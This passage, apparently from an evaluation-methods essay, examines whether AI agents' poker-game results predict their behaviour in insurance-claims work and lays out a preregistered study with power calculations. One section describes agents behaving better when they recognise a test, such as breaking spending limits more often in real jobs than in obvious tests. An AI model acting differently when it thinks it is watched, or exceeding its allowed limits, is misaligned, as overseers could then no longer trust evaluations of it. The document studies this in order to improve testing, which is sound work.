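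Evaluators can also set the facts in advance. An evaluator who inserts a known fault into a program knows the cause that the agent is looking for, just as the dealer knows the opponent's card. The hidden side tasks that Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their agents worked the same way.

### When a model recognises a game or a test

A game makes clear what kind of behaviour to expect and what counts as success, so an agent that bluffs in poker may still be honest with customers. It may also calculate pot odds carefully because the word "poker" prompts it to recall advice about them, then fail to make the same calculation about a warranty.

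Shadarevian and colleagues looked for one form of this effect. If the leading models won by recognising poker, their advantage should be greatest in the games closest to Kuhn and Leduc poker. With the five axes held fixed, a game's distance from poker had almost no relationship with how well it reproduced the ranking. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't come from memorised poker strategy. It doesn't show how the models behave outside games, because a model reading the rulebook for any of these games can tell that it is playing a game.

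Game results may also fail to carry over because the agent recognises that it is being tested. An agent that suspects an evaluation may take more care, or avoid conduct that it expects the evaluator to dislike. Suppose an agent breaks a spending limit in 1% of obvious tests and 5% of ordinary jobs. A company relying on the test results would expect 10 violations per thousand jobs when it should expect 50. This is a particular concern for game results because a test such as a poker game is hard to disguise.

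An evaluator can check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, or ask it at the end of the task whether the task seemed to be a test. Asking earlier could give the test away. Neither method is conclusive, since an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. An evaluator can learn more by comparing the agent's behaviour across versions of a task that look more or less like a test.

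### A study that could settle the question

A proper test of transfer would run the same agents in a game and on open-ended work, and would record predictions before anyone sees the work results. For example, it could test whether agents that ignore the evidence in an opponent's bet also ignore comparable evidence at work.

In the poker task, the agent plays Kuhn poker, holds the queen, and must call or fold after the first player bets. In half of the runs, the prompt states that the first player always bets a king and bluffs with one jack in three, so a player who bets has a jack 25% of the time. In the other half, the prompt states that the first player bets every jack, which raises the chance to 50% and makes calling worth an average of 1 chip more than folding. An agent that uses the evidence should call much more often in these runs. Its score is the difference between its calling rates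 in the two halves.

An insurance problem can have the same structure. Half of the customers in a group had a real loss, and each of them files a claim for $4,000. One in three of the other customers files a false claim for the same amount, so 25% of claims are false. Investigating a claim costs $1,000 and exposes it if it is false. Investigating therefore saves $3,000 on a false claim and loses $1,000 on a real one, in the same proportions as the poker call. If all of the customers without a loss file false claims, half of the claims are false and investigating gains $1,000 on average.

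Each agent would face four versions of the problem, which move step by step from the game to ordinary work.

| Version | What changes | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | – | – |
| Insurance problem with two listed options | The wording | The agent responds to the game setting or recognises a test |
| Same facts spread over emails and a spreadsheet, with no list of options | The agent must find the facts and think of investigating | The failure depends on how the problem is presented |
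| A week of simulated claims work containing planted false claims | Other duties compete for attention | The failure depends on workload or memory |

If scores agreed on the first two versions but differed on the third, the evaluator would know that the wording didn't cause the difference. Comparing poker directly with claims work would not rule out the wording.

The researchers would publish the model versions, prompts, scoring rules and criteria for excluding data before starting. They would run the poker task first and then file a predicted score for every agent in the claims work, as Shadarevian and colleagues did for their ten new games. The main result would be the correlation between predicted and actual scores, controlling for general ability. The researchers should measure general ability with several benchmarks, including at least one that tests long tasks with tools.

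Ten models would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation r at the usual threshold, a study with one control variable needs about

n = 4 + (2.8 ÷ z)² models, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

To detect a correlation of r = 0.5, for which z is 0.55, the study needs about 30 models. With ten models, it could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.8. Models from one company tend to resemble each other, so 30 models from three companies would provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

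Noisy scores make the problem worse. The correlation between two measurements is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub>), where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are their reliabilities, or how closely each measurement agrees with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.3, and the study needs about 86 models to detect it. There may not be that many suitable models, so collecting more decisions from each one makes more sense.

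Testing a remedy would need fewer models. The researchers could add a step to the poker harness that makes the agent write down how often each type of opponent would bet. If this improves its poker score, they would add the equivalent step to a random half of the claims runs and an irrelevant instruction of the same length to the other half. Improvement in both tasks would be better evidence of a common cause than a correlation between models, because the researchers would have changed the suspected cause themselves.

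The published plan should also state which results would count against transfer. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 would rule out any useful prediction, while one from −0.2 to 0.7 would be inconclusive. Even if the result is clearly positive, the evaluator should compare the poker test with a trial of the actual claims work that costs the same as 1,000 poker decisions. The poker test is worth running if it predicts later performance better than that trial or reveals a cause that the trial would miss.
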